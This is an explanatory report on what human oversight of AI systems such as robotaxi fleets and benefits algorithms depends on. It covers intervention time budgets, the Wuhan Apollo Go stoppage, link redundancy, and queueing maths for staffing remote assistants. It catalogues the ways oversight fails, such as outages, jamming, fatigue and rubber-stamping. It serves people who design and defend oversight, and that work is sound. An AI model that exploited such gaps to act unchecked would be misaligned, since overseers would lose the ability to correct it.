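# What human oversight of AI depends on besides system design: connections, staffing, fatigue, training and authority

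## What has to work before a person can stop an AI system

Human oversight of AI means having a person monitor an AI system in use and intervene when its behaviour or output creates a risk. It is a safeguard for systems whose errors nobody can fully predict, such as driverless cars, software that screens benefit claims and tools that read medical scans. The EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. The people who do this work are called overseers, though their job titles vary (remote assistant, caseworker, moderator). The provider builds the AI system and puts it on the market, while the deployer uses it and usually employs the overseer. Some firms, such as the robotaxi company Waymo, are both. A provider can build in a stop button, but only the deployer can ensure that a rested, trained person is nearby with the authority to press it.

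Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate, explicitly assigned activity that is effective when it makes harm less likely and less severe. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, add that an overseer must be "systematically prepared" and in a position to monitor consciously and intervene. On either definition, an employee who merely happens to sit in front of the screen is not an overseer. Training and good organisation are not themselves oversight, but a working group reported in *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) called them "necessary enablers" of it.

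### Approving, supervising and reviewing

A person can approve each action before it takes effect, supervise a system that acts on its own, or review its work afterwards. Researchers usually call the first arrangement "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop". Baum and Laux define the first as one where nothing happens without the person's contribution, and the second as one where the system carries on by default but the person can prevent, change or override what it does. Reviewing the work afterwards is a delayed form of this second role. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), for example, tutors read the records of students' chats with an AI and gave feedback on its answers. The students had already read those answers, so such corrections mostly protect people who ask later.

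A signature under every decision is weak evidence that anyone looked at it, even though requiring approval looks like the strictest of these forms of oversight because nothing gets through without consent. Baum and Laux argue that a person who rubber-stamps otherwise automated outputs provides no meaningful oversight, and that a true overseer can step in without having to take part in every decision. Others count approval as a form of oversight, partly because they define the term more loosely.

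Users also tend to review fewer of an AI system's actions over time. AI agents carry out multi-step tasks and ask their users for permission as they go, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how this blurs the line between user and overseer. New users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. In those sessions, users have moved from approving each action to supervising the agent.

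### The intervention path in two cases

After a problem arises, six things must happen before the system is safely stopped. Something must signal the problem, an overseer must be available, and the overseer must notice the signal, decide what to do and issue a command, which must then take effect. Together, these steps form the intervention path. Two hypothetical deployments illustrate it.

The first is a control room that supports 600 driverless cars in one city, day and night. Its staff are remote assistants, who advise a car or give it new goals but do not steer or brake it. One car comes to a street half blocked by a fallen tree. Its software finds no permitted way round, stops the car and sends a request with camera images over the mobile network. A free assistant picks it up, notices a power cable lying across the open lane, decides the car should turn back and sends a new route, which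 the car follows.

Real fleets work much like this. According to *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), remote assistants for Aurora's driverless trucks can only give information or advice. If a truck's request goes unanswered, it should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, that ends in a stable, stopped state called a minimal risk condition. Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, gave a similar account in a letter to Senator Edward Markey. Waymo's assistants do not watch the cars continuously. They wait in a general pool, answer one request and return to the pool. The car's software can discard their advice, and it resolves most of its requests before an answer arrives.

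Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). At that ratio, the imagined control room would have about 14 assistants. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars need help, which all seven companies questioned by Senator Edward J. Markey refused to disclose, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

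In the second case, a benefits office uses an algorithm that compares claims with tax records and proposes to stop some payments. A caseworker must confirm each proposal before it takes effect. For one claimant, the algorithm has spread three months of summer wages over the whole year. The proposal arrives in the queue with the reasons for it, and a caseworker who has time that day opens the file. The caseworker notices that the job ended in August, decides the proposal is wrong and rejects it, so the payment goes out as usual.

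Public agencies have failed at oversight even when staff had the means to override the system. Poland's employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and its advisers had formal authority to override it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), lists the obstacles they faced: excessive workloads, too little training, no clear guidance on when to override, and in some places local managers who discouraged or forbade overrides.

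The table separates what the system's design can supply at each step from what has to come from elsewhere.

| Step | The system's design supplies | The control room also needs | The benefits office also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Detection of trouble, and a request with images or grounds | Mobile coverage along the route, and power at both ends | Complete and current records on the claimant |
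| Overseer available | A queue that passes requests to free staff | Enough remote assistants on shift, including at peaks | Caseworkers with hours set aside for review |
| Notice | A readable display | Rested staff who can drop other work | Rested staff with enough minutes per file |
| Decide | The relevant facts and options | Training in local traffic rules and the software's weak points | Knowledge of benefit law, and guidance on overriding |
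| Command | A stop or override function | A working link back to the car, and permission to halt it | Permission to reject without fear of a reprimand |
| Effect | Software that carries out the command | A safe place to stop, and a crew to fetch the car | A payments department that acts on the rejection in time |

### The time budget

All six steps have to fit into the time budget, the time between the first sign of a problem and the moment when stopping the system no longer prevents the harm. As a sum:

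time for signal + wait for an overseer + notice + decision + command + effect ≤ time budget

Suppose one of the 600 cars is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when a pedestrian steps into the road 45 metres ahead. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 16 metres to stop, so it must start braking within the first 29 metres, which it covers in about 2.1 seconds. Waymo reports a median one-way latency, the delay before a message arrives, of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Sending images out and a command back would therefore take 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, leaving at most 1.8 seconds to find a free assistant and for that person to look, understand and act.

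A control room cannot guarantee an answer fast enough to prevent a collision. McNamara put the average time from request to advice at "a matter of seconds" and wrote that the requests are not meant for avoiding collisions. The car has to brake by itself, and remote assistants can help only with questions that can wait. Even then, time is limited if the car has stopped on a tram line or in front of a fire station.

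Staff in a benefits office have more time to intervene, but it is easier to waste. Suppose the algorithm proposes on 1 March to stop a payment due on 15 March. Reading the file takes twenty minutes, but it waits in the queue for eight days. The caseworker then asks the claimant for a payslip, which takes another six days to arrive. By then the fourteen days have passed and the claimant does not receive the rent money, although nobody worked slowly. More caseworkers would shorten the queue. The office could also keep paying until someone has confirmed the proposal, though it would sometimes overpay. This would be the office's equivalent of a car pulling over, but participants in the seminar that Langer and colleagues organised found it hard to say what a "safe state" means for systems that do not act in real time.

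### What an overseer needs, and where it comes from

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions to reliably reduce risk. Their argument is conceptual and they ran no experiment, but it is a good guide to what an overseer may lack.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, for example by pressing a stop button on a factory robot. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as pressing a button that does not work or taking an action that the workplace ignores by default. A remote assistant's causal power therefore depends on the network as well as the software, and a caseworker's depends on authority.

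Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, the risk and the available remedies. It depends on current information, training and time to look. It can fail even when the connection works and staff are available, as happened in Austin, Texas. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils, and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car, although able to discard bad advice, drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the American transport accident investigator, which has not yet determined the cause. Markey's office raised the possibility that the assistant saw outdated images.

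An overseer needs self-control, which is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through. Sterz and colleagues' paper gives the example of watching a fleet of driverless vehicles. If the work is so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering, oversight becomes ineffective. Severe lack of sleep has the same result. Whether an overseer can meet this requirement depends on shift lengths, breaks and workload, and no display can make up for getting these wrong.

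Finally, the person needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other interests. Targets and conflicting roles can undermine this even in decent people. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched welfare recipients' reported income against tax data, staff were formally responsible for checking the automated debt notices and had the power and understanding to object. But according to the EDPS, many passed the notices on without proper review because their performance targets rewarded volume.

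EDPS restates the four requirements but replaces Sterz and colleagues' "self-control" with "agency", meaning that the overseer must be able to override a decision when appropriate. This makes fatigue and lack of permission look like a single problem. Deployers do better to treat them separately, because rest fixes only fatigue.

Sterz and colleagues also hold that the first three requirements together make a person morally responsible. It follows that an assistant who has lost the connection, or a caseworker whose manager forbids overrides, is not responsible for the resulting harm, even if their job description assigns them that responsibility.

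Gaube and colleagues turn these requirements into a framework that a deployer can fill in, with three groups of factors that oversight depends on. Human factors are the overseers' knowledge, skills, motivation and behaviour. Technical factors include the reliability of the AI system, its interfaces and its warnings. Organisational factors are time, resources and clear responsibilities. Overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, then monitor again. For monitoring to succeed, the relevant information has to be available, and overseers have to detect it and interpret it correctly. For an intervention to succeed, overseers need the skill, willingness and authority to intervene, and the intervention must be feasible at that moment. The conditions for monitoring correspond to epistemic access, and those for intervention correspond largely to causal power.

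The framework also has a real-time layer for single outputs, a systemic layer for patterns across many cases and a compliance layer for legal and contractual duties. The benefits office needs the systemic layer as much as the real-time one, because a caseworker can correct the decision for one seasonal worker, but someone has to review hundreds of files to discover that the algorithm gets all seasonal workers wrong. Gaube and colleagues tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that each of two designated overseers would leave the work to the other. These were documentation exercises, so they show that the template can find gaps on paper, but not whether filling it in prevents harm. The template covers mobile networks and power supplies only briefly, although the control room cannot work without either.

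### Why the conditions have to be judged together

A deployer might check the connection, the staffing, the overseers' alertness, their training and their authority one at a time and find that each is in order 98% of the time. An intervention needs all five at once. If they fail independently of one another, the share of time in which all five hold is

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.904

or about 90%. For all five together to hold 98% of the time, each would have to hold about 99.6% of the time.

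Assuming that the five conditions fail independently is convenient but often wrong. All five would hold 98% of the time if they always failed in the same hours, and 90% of the time if they never did. Overlapping failures therefore raise the average, which is one reason to distrust it. The average counts a quiet night as much as a storm, but a deployer needs to know how often the arrangement works when someone has to intervene.

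Suppose an oversight arrangement lets a person intervene in 90 hours out of 100, and dangerous situations are five times as frequent in the other ten hours. For every 90 dangerous situations that arise when someone can intervene, 50 arise when nobody can. The arrangement therefore works 90% of the time but in only about 64% of dangerous situations (90 of 140).

This pattern is likely for a fleet of cars, because bad weather and power cuts create the need for help and obstruct it at the same time. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there in November 2026 after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Cars stranded by one storm need assistants in the same few minutes, and the storm can also cut power to the network or keep the next shift from getting to work. The city's blackout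 in December 2025 was a larger case. In a benefits office, the danger is greatest in the week after a change in the law, when the algorithm still applies the old rules, the caseworkers are learning the new ones and the queue is at its longest.

An overseer's judgement can also suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. Sterz and colleagues point out that this is especially likely when a system works reliably, because it is then rational to focus on other things. A caseworker who has confirmed two hundred correct proposals has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, and so reads it less carefully. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among those with experience.

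## Keeping the connection between the overseer and the system

A remote overseer can monitor and control the system only through the connection. The system sends its status (whether it is running, its location and its next planned action), requests for help, and the material needed to judge those requests, such as camera images or a claimant's tax records. The overseer sends back advice, approvals and commands to stop. A stop command is only a few bytes long, but it must arrive intact and in time. Live video from a car takes several megabits per second, though it is still useful if some detail is lost.

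Both ends also need to know that the connection still works. Engineers usually use a heartbeat, a short message that each end sends at fixed intervals, and treat several missed messages in a row as lost contact. Without a heartbeat, an overseer can mistake a broken connection for normal inactivity. A frozen camera image looks like the view from a car waiting at a red light, and an empty queue in the benefits office may mean either that the algorithm proposed nothing overnight or that its proposals never arrived. If each end sends a heartbeat every second and a car waits for five to go missing, it travels about 70 metres at 50 km/h before it registers the loss. A shorter wait would catch the loss sooner but make cars react to every brief gap in coverage.

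### How contact fails

An outage stops all communication between the overseer and the system, for example when a car enters a tunnel, a digger cuts a cable, or a power cut disrupts the mobile network, as in San Francisco's blackout. A delay is harder to notice because the picture on the overseer's screen keeps moving, so the overseer answers a question about a scene that has already changed.

When bandwidth runs short, video quality tends to suffer first. Suppose each car sends four camera streams of 2 megabits per second, for a total of 8. Twenty cars stuck behind the same closed road would need 160 megabits per second, which may be more than the nearest mast can receive while also handling phone traffic. The images then freeze or blur just when many cars need help, although short commands may still reach the cars.

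Jamming means drowning out a radio signal with noise on the same frequency. It can block the control link, satellite positioning or both, and an attacker can time it for the worst moment. Encryption does not prevent jamming, because it protects the content of a message but not its delivery. A link on another frequency may help. A cable also helps, which is why both armies in Ukraine fly drones that trail optical fibre.

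Losing the link can be serious when a machine is flown by a distant pilot. In *When Drones Fall from the Sky* (2014), Craig Whitlock of The Washington Post counted more than 400 major crashes of large American military drones since 2001, and found disrupted or lost links in more than a quarter of the worst crashes. Because this is a share of crashes, it does not show how often links fail in flight, and the lost link did not necessarily cause each crash. A driverless car also depends less on its remote assistant than those drones did on their pilots.

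Finally, the AI system and the overseer's console may run on the same cloud service, on computers rented from a company such as Amazon. One fault can then disable the system and hide the problem from the overseer. On 20 October 2025, an error in an automated system for managing network addresses disrupted Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia for much of the day. The affected products included Amazon's Ring home security cameras, which people use to watch their homes remotely.

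### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis stopped on the streets of Wuhan, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). The taxis belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. (Caixin Global, 2026, *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads*). Some cars stood in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (TechNode, 2026) reports several rear-end collisions. The police said nobody was hurt.

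One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was stranded on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road with lorries passing on both sides. Lu called the help number on the car's screen, but the system hung up each time, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. Lu got through on a separate hotline, waited nearly an hour for a promised specialist and then called the police, who arrived at about 11 p.m. with an Apollo Go driver. Another passenger called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

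Yet the emergency line worked for some passengers. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) repeats the account of a passenger who pressed the SOS button and spoke to an agent within about fifteen seconds. The agent blamed a network fault and let the passenger get out. Either a call centre with far more callers than staff or a partly broken phone system could explain this mixture of quick answers and endless waiting.

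The cause remains in dispute. The police gave a preliminary finding of "system failure", a term too broad to identify the cause. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that a recorded voice in Lu's car announced a "network issue" about half an hour after the car stopped. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many cars stopping at once pointed to a breakdown in communication with the backend rather than a failure of the driving software. An unnamed industry source quoted by FintecDaily thought instead that something unexpected had triggered the cars' safety self-check. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a retrospective published in July, states as fact that the cars lost contact with the cloud and stopped where they were, but names no source.

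These explanations are compatible, since losing contact could trigger a self-check that stops the car. Lost contact fits the recorded message, the agent's remark and the timing better than a fault in each car would. But the evidence is circumstantial, and Baidu had not published the cause or its remedies by September, according to FintecDaily.

Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service the next day. In April China stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, so companies could not enlarge their fleets, begin new tests or enter new cities, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg story, The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*. Three government agencies also told cities to review their own operations and strengthen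 safety monitoring. That review ended in late June and China gradually began issuing permits again, according to a later Bloomberg story, The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). By August passengers could again order Apollo Go cars in parts of Wuhan, mostly on quieter roads away from the centre.

### Tracing every dependency

A deployer can look for such weak points by tracing one request from the system to the overseer's screen and the answer back, and listing every device, supplier and power source on the way. For the control room with 600 cars, the list would include the cars' modems, the mobile network, the cloud service, the login service for the assistants' consoles, the building's power and internet line, and the passengers' emergency line. The deployer should then check what else would stop working if each item failed.

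Availability, the share of time during which a connection or service works, gives a first estimate of how much each item matters. A mobile network with 99.5% availability is down for 0.5% of the 8,760 hours in a year, or about 44 hours. If the modem, the cloud service (including login) and the control room's power and internet each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, the whole chain works for

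0.995 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.992

of the time. The control room would be out of contact with any given car for about 70 hours a year, although no single item is down for more than 44.

An annual figure doesn't show how long each interruption lasts or how many systems lose contact at once. Those 44 hours could be seven minutes every day, which a benefits office would hardly notice, or a single outage of nearly two days just before a payment deadline. Similarly, each of the 600 cars could be out of contact 0.5% of the time for two different reasons. If the causes are local to each car, about three cars are out of contact at any moment, whereas failures of the whole network would cut off all 600 together for 44 hours a year. Only network failures of this kind could produce an evening like the one in Wuhan.

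### Setting a latency limit

The limit on latency follows from the time budget introduced above:

longest acceptable round trip = time budget − wait for an overseer − notice − decision − effect

If the round trip takes 0.5 seconds and a person needs 1.5 seconds to react, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 28 metres before it begins to respond. Braking takes another 16 metres, so the car would stop after 44 metres, one metre short of the pedestrian in the earlier example, provided an overseer was already watching that car. If the delay were 0.5 seconds in each direction, the car would need 51 metres to stop and would hit the pedestrian.

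The companies that Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned reported average one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds and worst cases of up to 500 milliseconds. The last column of the table shows how far a car moves at 50 km/h during a round trip, not counting human reaction time. Where a company gave only one figure, the calculation assumes the same delay in both directions.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case | Distance during a round trip |
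|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | 3–4 m, at worst 14 m |
| Waymo, American centres | 150 ms | Not stated | 4 m |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | Not stated | 7 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not stated | 6 m |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | Not stated | 5 m |
| Zoox | Not stated | 333 ms | At worst 9 m |
| Aurora and Tesla | None given | None given | Unknown |

The figures are only roughly comparable. Waymo publishes a median, so half of its messages take longer, while Markey's office asked for averages. Motional's cars usually have a person on board to supervise them. Tesla's missing figure is the most troubling, because its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, and delay directly affects their control of it. Even at that speed, a car travels nine metres during a two-second delay.

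No federal standard in the United States sets a maximum delay for remote assistance. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no equivalent threshold for giving advice. In July 2026 the transport department opened a public docket for new guidance that will cover remote assistance, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The UN working group on automated driving listed remote assistance and connectivity among the matters its first rules do not cover, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Those rules were still in draft, and the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months from 30 July to object.

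When an overseer gives advice, a gap in contact usually matters more than a slow message. Suppose one of the 600 cars has stopped on a tram line and the next tram is 90 seconds away. Finding a free assistant takes 20 seconds, looking and deciding take 30, and driving clear takes 10. That leaves 30 seconds for network delays. An extra half-second of latency makes no difference, but the tram hits the car if contact drops for 40 seconds. The control room therefore needs one limit on the delay of a single message and another on the length of a gap in contact.

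Deployers should set both limits against the slow end of the range. If one message in 100 arrives late, independently of the others, an exchange of 40 messages has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of including at least one late message. In practice, delays often come in bursts, so fewer exchanges are affected, but each of those has more late messages.

A command can also be dangerous because it is based on old information. The console can display the age of each image, and the car can reject commands based on images older than a set limit. Zoox told Markey's office that its robotaxis would not follow guidance based on stale images if that guidance conflicted with what the car currently detected. This prevents some mistakes, but only when the car can interpret the scene well enough to detect the conflict, and it may have requested help because it could not.

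### Adding an independent second route

A second connection helps a great deal if it fails at different times from the first. Take two links that are each down 0.5% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down for

0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025

of the time, or about 13 minutes a year. But two mobile operators may rent space on the same mast, run their cables through the same duct or lose power in the same blackout. An event that disables several safeguards at once is called a common-cause failure. Engineers often estimate its effect with the beta-factor model. If q is the share of time that each link is down and β is the share of that downtime due to common causes, then

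share of time both links are down ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]²

The first term is the time lost to shared failures, and the second is the time when two separate failures overlap. With q = 0.005 and β = 0.1, the sum is 0.0005 + 0.00002 = 0.00052, or about 4.6 hours a year. That is about twenty times the downtime the pair would have if all failures were independent, even though shared causes account for only a tenth of each connection's downtime.

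A third link of the same kind would reduce the 4.6 hours by only about eleven minutes, because the shared failures would take it down too. Halving β would bring the total down to about 2.4 hours. The deployer should therefore spend on making the second route different from the first, for example with a satellite link beside a mobile one, separate power supplies, or a backup console hosted by another cloud company.

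Outage records give a rough estimate of β. If one link was down for 40 hours last year and the other was down during four of them, β is about 10%. The estimate will be too low if the year had no big storm or regional power cut, so the deployer should also ask suppliers which masts, cable routes and data centres they share.

Adding redundancy to one link in the chain does not make the other links more reliable. In the control room, adding a second network with β = 0.1 reduces the time out of contact from about 70 hours a year to about 31. Nearly all of the remaining time is due to the modem, the cloud service and the building.

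The second route does not have to carry everything the first does. A narrow link that sends a car's position and accepts the command "pull over at the next safe place" costs much less than one that carries four video streams. With only this link, the overseer could not judge an unclear scene but could still halt the fleet. However, every extra route gives attackers another way in, and the mechanism that switches between routes can also fail.

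### Choosing what the system does without contact

Redundancy cannot prevent every loss of contact, so someone has to decide in advance whether the system should then stop, continue or return to an earlier place or state.

Stopping suits systems whose errors do more harm than their absence. It is easy to specify and limits what can go wrong while nobody is watching. Several companies told Markey's office that their vehicles are often designed to reach a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over, when they cannot communicate with an assistant in time. His office objected that this assumes the car can get off the road without the assistant's guidance. Many of the cars that stopped in Wuhan were still on the road. According to Wang, Lu's car left the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded, which suggests that at least one of the cars could still drive. Unlike stopping one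 car, stopping a whole fleet also blocks roads, which delays ambulances and the crews who come to move the cars.

Continuing without a connection makes sense when the system can do most of its work alone and a sudden halt is dangerous. A driverless car that loses its link on a clear motorway is safer driving to the next exit than stopping in its lane. However, nobody can correct the system's errors during the outage. A deployer can limit this risk by restricting what the system may do without contact, such as letting a car finish its current trip but not accept a new one.

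A rough comparison of the two choices is

break-even outage = risk from one stop ÷ added risk per minute of continuing unsupervised

Suppose, using invented figures, that stopping in a live lane has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a crash, and that each minute of unsupervised driving adds a 1 in a million chance. Continuing is then safer for any outage shorter than 100 minutes. If the car can reach a lay-by and the risk from stopping falls to 1 in 100,000, the break-even point drops to ten minutes. Finding better places to stop can therefore change whether the car should stop or continue. Real figures are hard to get, but making even rough estimates requires a deployer to justify the choice.

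Many small drones return to their launch point when they lose the control signal. This brings the drone to a place where people can deal with it, and it may restore contact on the way. But the route back may be blocked, the battery may be too low, or a jammer that also blocks satellite positioning can leave the drone unable to find its way. Software can return to the last state that a person approved, as the benefits office would by continuing last month's payments.

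A sequence of these often works better than any one alone. A car could continue for a short time while it tries the second route, then drive to a safe place within reach, and stop in its lane only if it can't reach one. China is moving towards requiring this kind of independence. The June draft of its first mandatory standard for automated driving required a car to handle unstable communication or failed remote assistance with its own on-board system, according to the retrospective from 凤凰网科技. TechNode reports that the final version covers remote assistance and takes effect on 1 July 2027.

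Someone must also retrieve any machine that has stopped. Under rules that Shanghai issued in October 2026, companies must send staff to an immobilised driverless test vehicle within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide. One standby crew could do that for a single car, but if a hundred cars stopped at once, the company would need to already have an agreement with the police or towing firms.

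### Where power and internet are unreliable

Some deployers have to expect to lose contact with the system regularly. In *Energizing Health* (2023), the World Health Organization, the World Bank and their partners reported that power was unreliable in half of the health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa. More than one in ten facilities there and in South Asia had no electricity.

A rural clinic might use an AI tool to look for tuberculosis in chest X-rays, with a radiologist in the capital who must confirm each result. If the clinic has power for 90% of its opening hours, and a usable internet connection for 90% of the hours with power, it can reach the radiologist for 81% of its opening hours. Batteries or solar panels could bring that close to 90%, and a better internet connection would be the next thing to pay for after that.

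Many such clinics would do better with an arrangement that tolerates delay. The X-ray machine stores each image and sends it when the connection returns, and the radiologist replies the next day. That wait is acceptable for most suspected cases of tuberculosis but not for a collapsed lung, so the clinic needs another plan for emergencies, such as phoning a doctor or an ambulance.

An AI tool that runs on a computer in the clinic works without the internet, but the radiologist still cannot see its results when the connection is down. The more reliably the tool works offline, the easier it is for staff to start acting on results that nobody has confirmed. The software could mark these results as provisional, and the clinic should decide in advance which of them a nurse may act on. A public office with an unreliable connection faces the same choice if its caseworkers or their supervisors work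 elsewhere.

### Testing by cutting the connection

A backup that nobody has used under realistic conditions may not work. The control room should first cut the link to one car on a closed site and measure how long the car and the console each take to detect the loss, and where the car stops. It can then switch off the main network for a larger group of cars and check whether the second route keeps them all connected. A simulation of the whole fleet can show how many cars would block a road and how many passengers would call at once. The control room should test the emergency line separately, with the cloud service switched off.

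Slow and faulty connections need testing as well as dead ones. Engineers can add a second of delay, drop one message in twenty or freeze the video while the heartbeat continues. These tests catch consoles that keep showing an old image as if it were live.

Amazon reported that during its October 2025 outage, the site where customers request technical support switched to another region as planned, but a component that supplied account details began returning invalid responses and locked legitimate customers out for almost three hours. Amazon had designed the site to bypass that component if it didn't respond, but hadn't planned for invalid responses. The login service for an overseer's console could fail in the same way, so a test should include a login service that rejects everyone, and overseers should have another way to send a stop command when that happens.

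## Calculating how many overseers are needed

A working connection helps only if someone is free to answer. Companies and regulators often describe staffing as a ratio, such as one overseer per 40 vehicles, but whether that ratio is adequate depends on how often the vehicles request help and how long each request takes to handle. If each car sends one request every two hours, and each request takes 40 seconds, 40 cars keep their overseer busy for 22% of the time. If each car sends three requests an hour, and each takes two minutes, 40 cars create four hours of work every hour.

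To judge staffing, a deployer needs to know how often requests arrive, how long each takes and how many tend to arrive at once. Outsiders rarely get these figures. When the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked for request rates, Aurora (2026) replied only that the frequency "varies". The figures also go out of date as the software improves. According to Motional's letter to the senator, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of the company's remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026.

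### Offered load and waiting times

Offered load is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the hours each takes to handle. It equals the average number of overseers that the requests keep busy. If each of the 600 cars in the control-room example makes 0.5 requests an hour, at 40 seconds each, the load is

600 × 0.5 × 40 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 3.3

Three assistants would fall further behind every hour. Four could keep up on average, but requests arrive unevenly. Five may come within ten seconds, then none for a minute, and the assistants' idle time in that minute does not shorten the wait for cars that queued earlier.

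Engineers estimate the resulting waits with the Erlang C formula, which grew out of the Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang's work on telephone exchanges in the 1910s. It gives the chance that a new request finds every overseer busy. With c overseers and an offered load of A,

X = (Aᶜ ÷ c!) × c ÷ (c − A)

chance of waiting C = X ÷ (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + X)

The terms 1, A, A²/2! and so on are the relative weights of having no requests in hand, one, two, and so on up to one fewer than the number of overseers. X is the combined weight of all situations in which every overseer is busy. A new request must wait in those situations, so the formula divides X by the total weight of all situations. For six assistants and a load of 3.3, X is 4.29 and the other terms add up to 24.64, so C = 4.29 ÷ 28.93 ≈ 0.15, which means about 15% of requests have to wait.

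Most of those waits are short. If each request takes h seconds to handle, then

share answered within t seconds = 1 − C × e^(−(c − A) × t ÷ h)

which comes to 98% for t = 30 seconds. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of assistants. "Answered" here means that an assistant has picked up the request, not that the car has its advice.

| Assistants on duty | Time each spends busy | Requests that wait | Answered within 30 seconds | Mean wait |
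|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 66% | 60% | 39 s |
| 5 | 67% | 33% | 91% | 8 s |
| 6 | 56% | 15% | 98% | 2 s |
| 7 | 48% | 6% | 99.6% | Under 1 s |

Cutting the number of assistants from six to four would raise the mean wait from 2 seconds to 39, even though six can look like too many because they are idle 44% of the time. If one of the six were out sick, nearly a tenth of requests would wait longer than half a minute.

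Larger fleets need fewer assistants per car. With the same request rate per car and the same handling time, answering 98% of requests within 30 seconds takes two assistants for 60 cars, six for 600 and 38 for 6,000. That is 30, 100 and about 158 cars per assistant. A small deployer that copies the ratio of a large one will therefore be short of staff.

More requests have to wait when a deployer divides its staff into groups that can't take each other's work. Waymo matches each request with an assistant who holds the certificate for that type of task, according to Ryan McNamara's letter to the senator. Certification is sensible, but it means fewer assistants can answer each request. If the control room's six assistants worked as two separate groups of three, each taking half the requests, 30% of requests would wait instead of 15%.

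Erlang C also assumes that every car waits until it gets an answer. Cars that often resolve the question themselves before an answer arrives, as Waymo's do, should wait less than the formula predicts. A more dangerous assumption is that requests arrive independently and at a steady average rate. This is roughly true of a fleet spread across a city on an ordinary day, but it fails when one event causes many cars to request help at once.

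### When requests arrive together

Suppose a blackout makes each car request help ten times as often, or five times per hour of driving. With all 600 cars moving, the offered load would be 33, but six assistants can handle only six. Erlang C would no longer give an answer, because it requires capacity to exceed load. The queue would still not grow forever, because a car makes no new requests while it is stopped and waiting.

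Little's law shows where the queue settles. It holds for almost any queue that has reached a steady state: the average number of requests in the system equals the rate at which they pass through it multiplied by the average time each spends there. Six assistants who take 40 seconds per request answer 540 an hour between them. Each car drives for an average of 12 minutes (0.2 hours) between requests and then stands still for R hours until it has its answer. All 600 cars are either driving or standing, so

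600 = 540 × (0.2 + R)

R = 0.91 hours, or about 55 minutes

About 490 cars (540 × 0.91) are stopped, and only about 110 are still driving. A tenfold rise in requests has increased the mean time to an answer from 42 seconds to almost an hour.

About 240 cars would be standing after eight minutes and 450 after half an hour. If the power then came back and the cars returned to their normal request rate, six assistants would need about 85 minutes to clear a full queue, because new requests would keep arriving while they worked through the old ones.

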